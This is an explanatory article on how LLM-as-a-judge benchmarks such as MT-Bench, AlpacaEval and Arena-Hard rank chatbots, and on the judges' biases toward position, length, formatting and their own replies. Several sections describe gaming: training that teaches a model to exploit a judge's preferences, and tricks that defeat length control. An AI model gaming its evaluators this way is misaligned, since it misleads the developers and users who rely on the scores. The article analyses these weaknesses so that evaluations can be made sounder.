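# Arena-Hard and LLM-as-a-judge benchmarks: how far automated model rankings can be trusted when the judge can be gamed

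## How a judge model turns chat replies into a ranking

Judge-graded benchmarks rank chatbots by having one language model assess the replies of others. A developer sends a fixed list of prompts to the chatbot under test and passes its replies to a second model, the judge, which either scores each reply or picks the better of two. The benchmark adds up the judge's decisions to give each chatbot a total score, then ranks the chatbots by that score. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval brought the method into wide use in 2023. Arena-Hard, which researchers at UC Berkeley released in April 2024, applies it to 500 difficult requests from real users. Developers use such scores mainly to choose between versions of their own models.

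The ranking is useful only if the judge's decisions reflect what people would have preferred. But a judge model has consistent biases, and a developer who learns them, or a training process that happens to exploit them, can raise a model's score without improving its replies.

### Why a judge at all

A short script can grade many tests of language models, such as multiple-choice tests, without a judge. But a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the MT-Bench prompts, has no single right answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that it is extremely hard to write rules for grading such replies. They also argued that the older method of counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer does not work, because two good replies may share very few words.

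Tests with an answer key also miss part of what people want from a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a version of it tuned for conversation, both got the substance right. When the user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B explained interest rates, inflation and jobs.

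Chatbot Arena, a public site, ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous models' replies to their own prompt and asking which is better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because it is difficult to hold thousands of strangers to one grading scale (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or about 8,000 votes per model, and the site was collecting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. A new model would therefore need every vote on the site for four to eight days to reach the average. A developer comparing a dozen training snapshots cannot wait that long, and hard technical prompts call for experts, who cost more. Running Arena-Hard on one model costs about 20 dollars, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Arena-Hard uses a judge model in place of the voters, and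 researchers evaluate the judge by comparing its ranking with the human ranking, which is the order of models that the votes produce.

### One Arena-Hard comparison, step by step

In Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each ranked model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model, not with those of the other ranked models. In the first version, the baseline was GPT-4-0314, an early release of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the judge was usually the later GPT-4 Turbo.

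Li and colleagues printed one judged example in full. The prompt asks for a folk-style melody in ABC notation, a way of typing music as letters and numbers. GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo each wrote a tune. The judge must first write its own answer, then compare both replies with that answer and correct any mistakes, and then consider whether each reply is helpful, relevant and concise. After explaining its assessment, it must choose one of five verdicts: the first reply is significantly better, slightly better, tied with the second, slightly worse or significantly worse. In this example, the judge composed a melody, praised the traditional two-part structure of GPT-4's tune and rated that tune slightly better.

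The judge's explanation reads well but contains an error that anyone who knows the notation can check. Both tunes are marked 4/4, but GPT-4's bars hold two beats and GPT-3.5 Turbo's hold three. The judge repeated that both were in 4/4 and reported no significant mistakes in either.

Judges tend to favour a reply because of its position, so Arena-Hard runs every comparison a second time with the replies in the opposite order. Zheng and colleagues had counted a win only if the judge preferred the same model both times, and treated inconsistent verdicts as a tie. Arena-Hard keeps both verdicts instead.

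The next step turns verdicts into numbers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) coded each verdict from −2 (a clear loss for the tested model) to 2 (a clear win) and averaged the scores from the two answer orders. If GPT-3.5 Turbo is the tested model and GPT-4 the baseline, the verdict above counts as −1. If the judge then called a tie with the order swapped, the prompt would score −0.5, a narrow loss. Arena-Hard instead counts a clear preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win.

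The choice of coding matters more than it may seem. Take a model with two slight wins and one clear loss:

- Counting wins alone, it has won two comparisons of three, or 67%.
- On the scale from −2 to 2, its average is exactly zero, which corresponds to 50%.
- With Arena-Hard's weights, it has two wins against three losses, or 40%.

Li and colleagues wanted heavy losses to weigh more, and found that this helped to tell models apart.

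With 500 prompts and two orders, each model gets 1,000 verdicts, which Arena-Hard converts into a win rate against the baseline. The baseline scores 50 by definition. To show how much the result depends on the particular prompts, the benchmark adds a bootstrap confidence interval. It draws a new sample of the same size from the existing comparisons, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every score. After many repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post in which LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced Arena-Hard, used 100 repetitions. Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4, with an interval from 57.1 to 62.8, and was clearly ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet at 46.8. The intervals for Claude 3 Haiku at 41.5 and Llama 3 70B at 41.1 overlapped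 almost entirely, so their scores don't show which model is better.

Two verdicts on the same prompt are not independent, since they concern the same pair of replies. Yorke therefore resampled whole prompts, which is safer than resampling individual verdicts. With either method, the confidence interval covers only random sampling variation. If a judge is wrong in the same direction on every prompt, the interval will be narrow but centered on the wrong score.

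### From win rates to strengths

Behind the reported win rates is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each system a strength and derives from the strengths the chance that one system beats another. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If A and B are equally strong, each has a one-half chance of winning. The formula is easier to work with in odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, because the odds that A beats B are e^(a − b).

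Suppose model A beats the baseline 75% of the time and model B beats it 60% of the time. A's odds are 75 to 25, or 3, and B's are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With the baseline's strength set at zero, A's strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and B's is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. A's odds against B are 3 divided by 1.5, or 2, so the formula predicts that A would beat B two-thirds of the time, even though the two were never compared directly.

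In practice, a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Chiang and colleagues do this with Chatbot Arena's votes, and LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, fits the same statistical model. Fitting is useful on Chatbot Arena because the votes link many different pairs. Arena-Hard compares each model only with the baseline, so the fit reduces to the arithmetic above. Without extra terms or penalties, each strength is the logarithm of the model's odds of beating the baseline, and converting it back gives the win rate. LMSYS described the fitted scores as more stable than plain win rates, but in this simple form the two should be the same. The statistical model becomes useful on Arena-Hard once analysts add terms for things like reply length.

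Comparing each model with a single baseline requires far fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. Judging every pair took 173,250 comparisons per judge, against 16,500 for one baseline. This shortcut assumes transitivity: if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A should beat B. No set of strength scores can represent three models that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Later audits have measured how often judges produce such circles.

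Bradley–Terry requires margins to combine as its formula prescribes, in addition to preferences that aren't circular. Suppose that, across 100 prompts, model A is a little better than the baseline on 75 and a little worse on 25, while model B is far better on 60 and far worse on 40. The benchmark ranks A first and predicts that it beats B two times in three. But in a direct contest B would win 60 to 40, because it beats A on the 60 prompts where it is far better than the baseline and loses on the other 40. The prediction fails, even though no preferences are circular and the judge has made no mistake, because the win counts against the baseline don't show how large each win was.

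### Comparing two replies or scoring one

Instead of comparing pairs of replies, a judge can score one reply at a time, say from 1 to 10. This needs only one judgment per reply and no baseline. Zheng and colleagues expected that single scores might miss small differences between replies and might shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

There is good evidence that a judge model distinguishes between replies better when it compares them directly than when it scores each one separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of replies both ways. When GPT-5 scored the replies separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, because it used only about 20 distinct values. When it compared them directly, 3.9% tied. Where the separate scores had tied but reference labels favoured one reply, direct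 comparison picked that reply 78.5% of the time.

But a judge that rarely declares a tie will also pick a winner when neither reply is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models judged paired replies on a ten-point scale, and the average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, which was not statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when they compared the replies directly, and the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated.

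When two replies are close, a judge's choice may have little to do with quality. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took replies that a judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two replies directly, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately. When they paired replies that both followed every formatting instruction, their four open-weight judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave both replies the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately.

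These results seem compatible. A direct comparison reveals differences in quality that coarse scores blur, but when two replies are equally good, the judge has little besides tone and length to choose by. Scoring one reply at a time isn't safe from manipulation either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which replies written to deceive the judge succeeded more easily against single scores than against direct comparisons.

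### Measuring agreement

Researchers check a judge-graded ranking against the human ranking, usually with a rank correlation. This is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

Spearman's correlation is based on how far each model's rank differs between two rankings. For n models, it is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If people rank four models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, two models have moved by one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Kendall's correlation is based on the order of each pair of models. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

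Spearman's and Kendall's correlations can differ when the judge ranks one model much higher or lower than people do. If people rank four models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them D, A, B, C, Spearman's correlation is −0.2 and Kendall's is 0. A Spearman figure from one study is therefore not directly comparable with a Kendall figure from another.

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of how well two judges agree prompt by prompt, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two judges choose between the same two models on 100 prompts and agree on 80. If each judge picks the first model half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 50 prompts, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6. If each picks the first model 80% of the time, the agreement expected by chance rises to 68, and kappa falls to about 0.38. With five-level verdicts, researchers often use a weighted kappa,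 which counts verdicts that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

### Noise, bias and gaming

A judge-graded ranking can go wrong in three ways, and the remedies are different.

Random noise is variation that doesn't consistently favour either model. A hosted judge may return different verdicts on the same replies, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. When Yorke reran an unchanged Arena-Hard setup, 105 prompts changed outcome between the first two runs. Of these, 56 moved towards the tested model and 49 towards the baseline, so most of the changes cancelled out and the total shifted by only about a point. Using more prompts or more runs reduces this noise.

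A judge that systematically favours long replies skews scores in the same direction on every prompt, so adding prompts only makes the biased score more precise. This bias does not necessarily distort the ranking, however. If all the models write replies of about the same length, a preference for long replies will not move any of them up or down.

Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in quality, usually by exploiting a bias that was harmless until then. It can happen unintentionally, because training that rewards high scores can teach a model to exploit the same bias. Gaming can also be hard to distinguish from improvement. Li and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, to explain things in as much detail as possible, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 with no change to the model. Some of that rise may be deserved because users may find detailed answers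 more helpful, as LMSYS had noted of a similar test.

A judge's good correlation with human ratings is weak protection against gaming. For example, suppose the judge's score is the quality people see plus points for "polish", a surface feature they don't care about.

| Model | Quality to people | Polish | Judge's score | Judge's score after A is optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 25 | 90 |
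| B | 35 | 3 | 38 | 38 |
| C | 50 | 6 | 56 | 56 |
| D | 65 | 4 | 69 | 69 |
| E | 80 | 5 | 85 | 85 |

At first the judge and the people rank the models in the same order, so both rank correlations are 1. A's developer then trains it to score well with the judge. Its polish rises from 5 to 70 while its quality stays at 20, and A, still the worst model, moves to first place in the judge's ranking. Spearman's correlation falls to 0 and Kendall's to 0.2. The judge has rewarded polish in the same way from the start, but polish varied by only 3 points among ordinary models while quality varied by 60, so the original check could not have revealed this. A correction could subtract the points for polish, but only if someone had measured it.

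Real judges can perform poorly even when they only choose among existing replies. Training puts much more pressure on a judge, because it also changes which replies the model writes. Landesberg tested only selection. In the main test, GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, a level that developers often accept. Yet choosing the reply with the top score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew poor replies from every model, and both the judge's scores and the labels reflected that. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and ties were common. If four replies are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, a random pick is worth about 0.74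 on average and misses the best reply three times in four.

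## 2023 to early 2024: GPT-4 replaces human voters and rewards long answers

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval both appeared in 2023 with GPT-4 as the judge. The main argument for replacing human voters with a model was that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This was true of the votes studied, but the headline figure of 85% agreement excludes ties. The same study also found that model judges tended to favour the reply shown first and could score a reply higher because it was padded. By early 2024 AlpacaEval needed a statistical correction because developers could raise a model's score just by asking it to write more.

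### The two benchmarks

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories such as writing, roleplay, coding and maths. The follow-up to a request for a blog post about Hawaii, for example, is to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10, and a model's result is its average over all 160 replies. In the first published results, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61.

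GPT-4 was unreliable at grading maths. Zheng and colleagues had it compare pairs of replies to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 comparisons it accepted a wrong answer, sometimes to a problem it could solve when asked directly. Telling it to solve the problem before judging cut the failures to 6, but it still often copied a mistake from the replies it was judging. When the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate request and gave it that solution as a reference, failures fell to 3.

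The scores also showed early on that a small set of good conversations could teach a model the style GPT-4 preferred as a judge while adding little knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Vicuna-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a full set with almost 80 times as much text. The two versions scored 5.95 and 6.00 on MT-Bench, up from 2.74 before this training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the version trained on the small set scored 37.3 and the other 47.1, up from 35.2.

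AlpacaEval, from Stanford, has 805 single instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo of the university's Alpaca chatbot. A judge compares each reply with a baseline model's reply, in random order, and the model's score is its win rate. The first version used OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 as the baseline. GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, which left little room to rank anything stronger. AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge. It also replaced yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities, so a reply the judge prefers with 70% probability adds 0.7 of a win.

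Running AlpacaEval takes under three minutes and costs less than 10 dollars, according to its documentation. Its makers recommended it for quick checks during development and warned against using it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### Agreement with human voters

To compare GPT-4 with people, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 voters, mostly graduate students, and asked each to judge replies to at least 20 MT-Bench questions. The voters cast about 3,000 votes on replies from six models. The researchers defined agreement as the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen voter give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. One calculation of agreement counted ties, including GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts, as a third possible verdict. The other dropped every comparison that either side called a tie.

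| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a voter, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two voters, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a voter, second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two voters, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

With either method, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter about as often as a second human did. But the claim of more than 80% agreement holds only without ties, and dropping them removed 36% of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a voter.

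Leaving out ties also hides how much judges differ. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with voters 87% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 84%. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed 64% of the time and Claude-v1 53%. Claude-v1 often changed its verdict when the replies swapped places, and the figure without ties excludes those comparisons, which were a large share of the total.

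The rate at which two people agree is also lower than the rate a judge could reach. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one-third, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared individual voters with the majority verdict, which gives the highest agreement any judge could reach. On first turns this ceiling was 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4's 66% and 85% are less impressive by comparison, although the ceiling is somewhat too high, since each person's own vote appears to count towards the majority.

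AlpacaEval ran a similar check with paid crowd workers, four for each of about 650 instructions. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict 69.2% of the time, while a single worker matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. GPT-4 did better because it was more consistent. A single GPT-4 verdict differed from GPT-4's own usual verdict in only 14.6% of cases, compared with 34.3% for one worker's vote against the majority of the others. Yet GPT-4's usual verdict differed from the workers' usual verdict on 28.4% of instructions. Running GPT-4 more times would not reduce that disagreement, though AlpacaEval considered the figure probably an overestimate because each instruction had only four human votes.

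A rule that always picks the longer reply matched the crowd workers' majority 62.2% of the time, only seven percentage points below GPT-4. Across nine models, GPT-4's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the workers' ranking, while the length rule's correlation was 0.27. Nine models are too few for a precise correlation, but the gap is wide enough to show that two methods can agree with people at similar rates on single prompts and still rank models very differently.

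Agreement also depends on how much the models differ in strength. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with voters on nearly 100% of untied comparisons when one model was much stronger, but on only about 70% when the two were close. Developers choosing between two versions of the same model are usually comparing models that are close in strength.

Newer judges have barely improved on GPT-4's votes. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 2,391 of the MT-Bench comparisons. With ties excluded, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it, because correcting 85% for a 50% chance of agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest seems to come from ties, which the kappas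 include. If all three verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, nearly the same as GPT-4 achieved in 2023.

The limit probably comes from the votes, since two people agree with each other on only about two-thirds of these comparisons. On JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct, the same 21 judges had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88, and the newest models were mostly near the top.

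### Tests for position, padding and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias with pairs of replies that were hard to tell apart. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever reply came first, as Claude-v1's did on 75% of all pairs. Part of Claude-v1's bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

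Position mattered much less when the replies differed clearly in quality. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. It was also more consistent on maths and coding pairs (86%) than on writing pairs (42%) or humanities pairs (36%). So position bias was worst on open-ended questions, which are the ones that need a judge.

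A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Adding three worked examples to GPT-4's instructions raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human voters stayed about the same. The longer instructions also made each judgment four times as expensive.

To test for verbosity bias, the researchers took 23 MT-Bench replies that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 restate the list items without adding any information. They put the restated items in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. They then asked each judge to compare the padded reply with the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%). All three judges called a tie when the two replies were identical.

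GPT-4's result was reassuring, but the test covered only crude repetition. A judge that detects a duplicated list may still reward a reply padded with background, caveats and examples that the user doesn't need. AlpacaEval soon showed that GPT-4 judges strongly favored longer replies.

The third test, of whether judges favour their own replies, which the researchers called self-enhancement, was inconclusive. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate 10% higher, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself at all. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to draw a conclusion, and noted that a controlled test is difficult because rewriting a reply in another model's style may change its quality. Later studies, including *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), have found clearer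 signs of self-preference.

### How length control works

AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge was known early on to prefer long replies. When one reply was noticeably longer, the judge chose it 68% of the time, and human annotators chose it 64% of the time. AlpacaEval therefore treated the preference as mostly human and did not correct for it. This became a problem once model developers used the leaderboard as a target, because they could make replies longer without adding content.

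In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what a model's win rate would be if its replies were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's verdicts. For one model and one instruction, it can be written as

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ),

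where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The three terms are:

- θ, the difference in strength between the model and the baseline.
- φ · tanh(d / s), the effect of length. Here d is the model's reply length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much length helps this model with the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so that a reply two standard deviations longer counts for only slightly more than a reply one standard deviation longer (0.96 against 0.76).
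- ψ · γ, the effect of the instruction. Here γ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that matters for this model.

After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the chance of winning for each of the 805 instructions, and average the results to get the length-controlled win rate.

A hypothetical model is weaker than the baseline (θ = −0.40), and its replies are one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.80, its length term is 0.80 × 0.76, or about 0.61. In this example, the benchmark has only two instructions, one that suits the model (ψ · γ = 0.50) and one that doesn't (ψ · γ = −0.50).

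| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with the length term | 0.71 | −0.29 | |
| Chance of winning | 67% | 43% | 55% |
| Sum without the length term | 0.10 | −0.90 | |
| Chance of winning at equal length | 52% | 29% | 41% |

The raw score puts the model ahead of the baseline, and the corrected score puts it clearly behind.

The regression can estimate φ because the difference in length between a model's reply and the baseline's varies across instructions. If the model wins mostly on the instructions where its reply is unusually long, the fit attributes those wins to length. But a long reply may win because the instruction called for detail and the model supplied it. The formula has no direct measure of quality on each instruction, so it can remove some deserved wins as length bias.

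Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the instructions once, from all models together, and fitted the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change the scores of the others. The baseline still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline still turns a 30% win rate into a 70% one.

### What length control changed

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models, including the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. They then compared the scores with those for ordinary replies.

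| Win rate (%) | GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 2.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, concise replies | 22.9 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Raw, ordinary replies | 50.0 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Raw, detailed replies | 64.3 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| Length-controlled, concise replies | 41.9 | 21.6 | 18.2 | 15.8 |
| Length-controlled, ordinary replies | 50.0 | 30.2 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
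| Length-controlled, detailed replies | 51.6 | 33.8 | 30.3 | 22.0 |

Before the correction, one sentence of instructions could move the baseline's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. Claude 2.1 could raise its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4% just by writing more, overtaking GPT-4, whose ordinary replies scored 15.8%. After the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and Claude 2.1's detailed replies only matched GPT-4's ordinary ones.

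However, the baseline's result overstates how well the method works. After the correction, Claude 2.1's scores still spanned 12 points, down from 15, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's span grew from 5.4 points to 6.2. Relative to each model's score, though, the variation fell on average from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in helpfulness.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, the highest of any automatic benchmark that Dubois and colleagues knew of. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07), because there were so few models and the correlation was already high.

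The largest changes in rank fit the idea that some developers had been exploiting length, deliberately or not. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies averaged about half the length of the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, with replies longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Proprietary models generally gained, and the biggest losers were open models tuned with preference feedback. AlpacaEval was a natural target for the developers of those open models, but the changes in rank don't show what they intended, because training on preferences that favour long replies would produce the same pattern.

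Dubois and colleagues also looked for ways to cheat the correction. A developer could drastically shorten the replies that a model was likely to lose with anyway, so that the regression attributed the losses to length. When they did this to GPT-4's replies, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on φ, so that the fit explains wins and losses by the model's strength first and uses length only for what strength can't explain. The penalty reduced the inflated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The same trick gained 40.8 points under another method that users had proposed, which averages separately over the prompts where the model's reply was longer and those where it was shorter. Later in 2024, other researchers beat length control with fixed replies that ignored the prompt.

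### The same biases in newer judges

All of these results come from judges that are now outdated. Soumik (2026) tested five newer ones between April and June 2025 and published the results in April 2026 as *Judging the Judges*. To measure verbosity bias, Soumik had a model expand 50 short replies to almost three times their length without adding facts. Another 50 pairs presented the same content with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and as plain prose. In the table below, a score of +1 means that the judge always preferred the longer or formatted reply, and −1 means that it always preferred the other.

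| Judge | Preference for the longer reply | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Verbosity bias therefore differs between model families in size and direction. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for short replies is uncertain because it rests on a net difference of six pairs out of 50, but the contrast with Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is large. The judges also responded to more than length. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, every judge preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

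Formatting influenced four of the five judges more than length did. People seem to care less about formatting. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Length control adjusts only for length, so it does not correct for formatting.

Other recent evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of their 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they caution that they used only one set of judging instructions. MT-Bench replies also differ in many ways besides padding, which could mask a preference for length. Mikhailov and colleagues made a more informative comparison between judges and human annotators on the same pairs of replies, many from AlpacaEval. Ten of their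 twelve judges chose the longer reply more often than the humans did.

Making summaries equally long is another way to separate length from quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare news summaries, and the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. When they made the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article, the slightly longer summary won 57%.

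Position bias also persists, although Soumik described it as negligible. Soumik tested judges on pairs of identical replies, which even the judges of 2023 could call a tie. Replies that are close but different are a harder test. When Zarei and colleagues made judges choose between summaries of equal length, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Letting them call a tie and having them assess each criterion before deciding cut disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) found that even Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 had this problem when asked to pick the sounder of two nearly identical research designs. They were right 86% to 88% of the time in a single order, but right in both orders only 78%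 to 79% of the time.

The usual remedy for position bias, judging both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts differ, can make a judge less accurate. Soumik tested it on LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one reply is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o, from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama. On MT-Bench, where 24% of the human verdicts in Soumik's sample were ties, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% and made little difference to most other judges.

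Much of the loss on LLMBar follows from how the test counts ties. If a judge picks the better reply in one order and the worse reply in the other, judging in just one order is right half the time, but declaring a tie is always wrong because every LLMBar pair has a winner. GPT-4o's drop of 11 points would result if its verdict depended on the order in about 22% of pairs. A benchmark that counts a tie as half a win would not lose those points, since the right and wrong verdicts average out. The result is a reason to avoid discarding correct verdicts as ties, but it doesn't justify judging in only one order.

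Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict worked better on the adversarial pairs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, and GPT-4o and Llama gained three to four percentage points. But on the padded replies, the same instruction moved GPT-4o from near neutrality (−0.04) to a clear preference for the longer version (+0.26).

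## 2024 to 2025: How Arena-Hard was built and validated

Arena-Hard was designed to tell strong models apart and to be cheap to rebuild as models improved. Language models picked its difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena's logs. In a 2024 check against the human ranking of 20 models, it separated far more pairs of models than MT-Bench and followed the human order slightly better than AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard paper then adds style control, a correction for length and formatting, and concludes that developers can no longer use either to game the benchmark. The paper tested this on models instructed to write differently, but not on models trained to please a judge.

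### Choosing 500 prompts

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's questions by hand, which is slow to repeat whenever models become too good for a test. BenchBuilder, the pipeline behind Arena-Hard, automates this work. It starts from 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena, many of them too simple or vague to show much about a good model.

BenchBuilder first sorts the prompts by topic. An OpenAI embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts about similar things get similar numbers. One algorithm compresses these lists, and another groups prompts whose lists are similar. This produced more than 4,000 topic clusters, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a short description of each.

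A language model next checks every prompt against seven criteria and gives one point for each that the prompt meets:

- It asks for a specific output.
- It requires knowledge of one or more particular fields.
- It has several components, variables or levels of reasoning.
- It calls for active problem-solving.
- It calls for some creativity.
- It requires a technically accurate reply.
- It relates to a real-world use.

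Each cluster's score is the average of its prompts' scores. Clusters about game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while one about design styles and their influences scored low. LMSYS reports that for the first version, 250 clusters averaged at least 6 out of 7, and the researchers drew two prompts at random from each to get 500. Drawing two per cluster prevents a few popular programming questions from filling the benchmark, which could have happened if the researchers had taken the 500 highest-scoring prompts.

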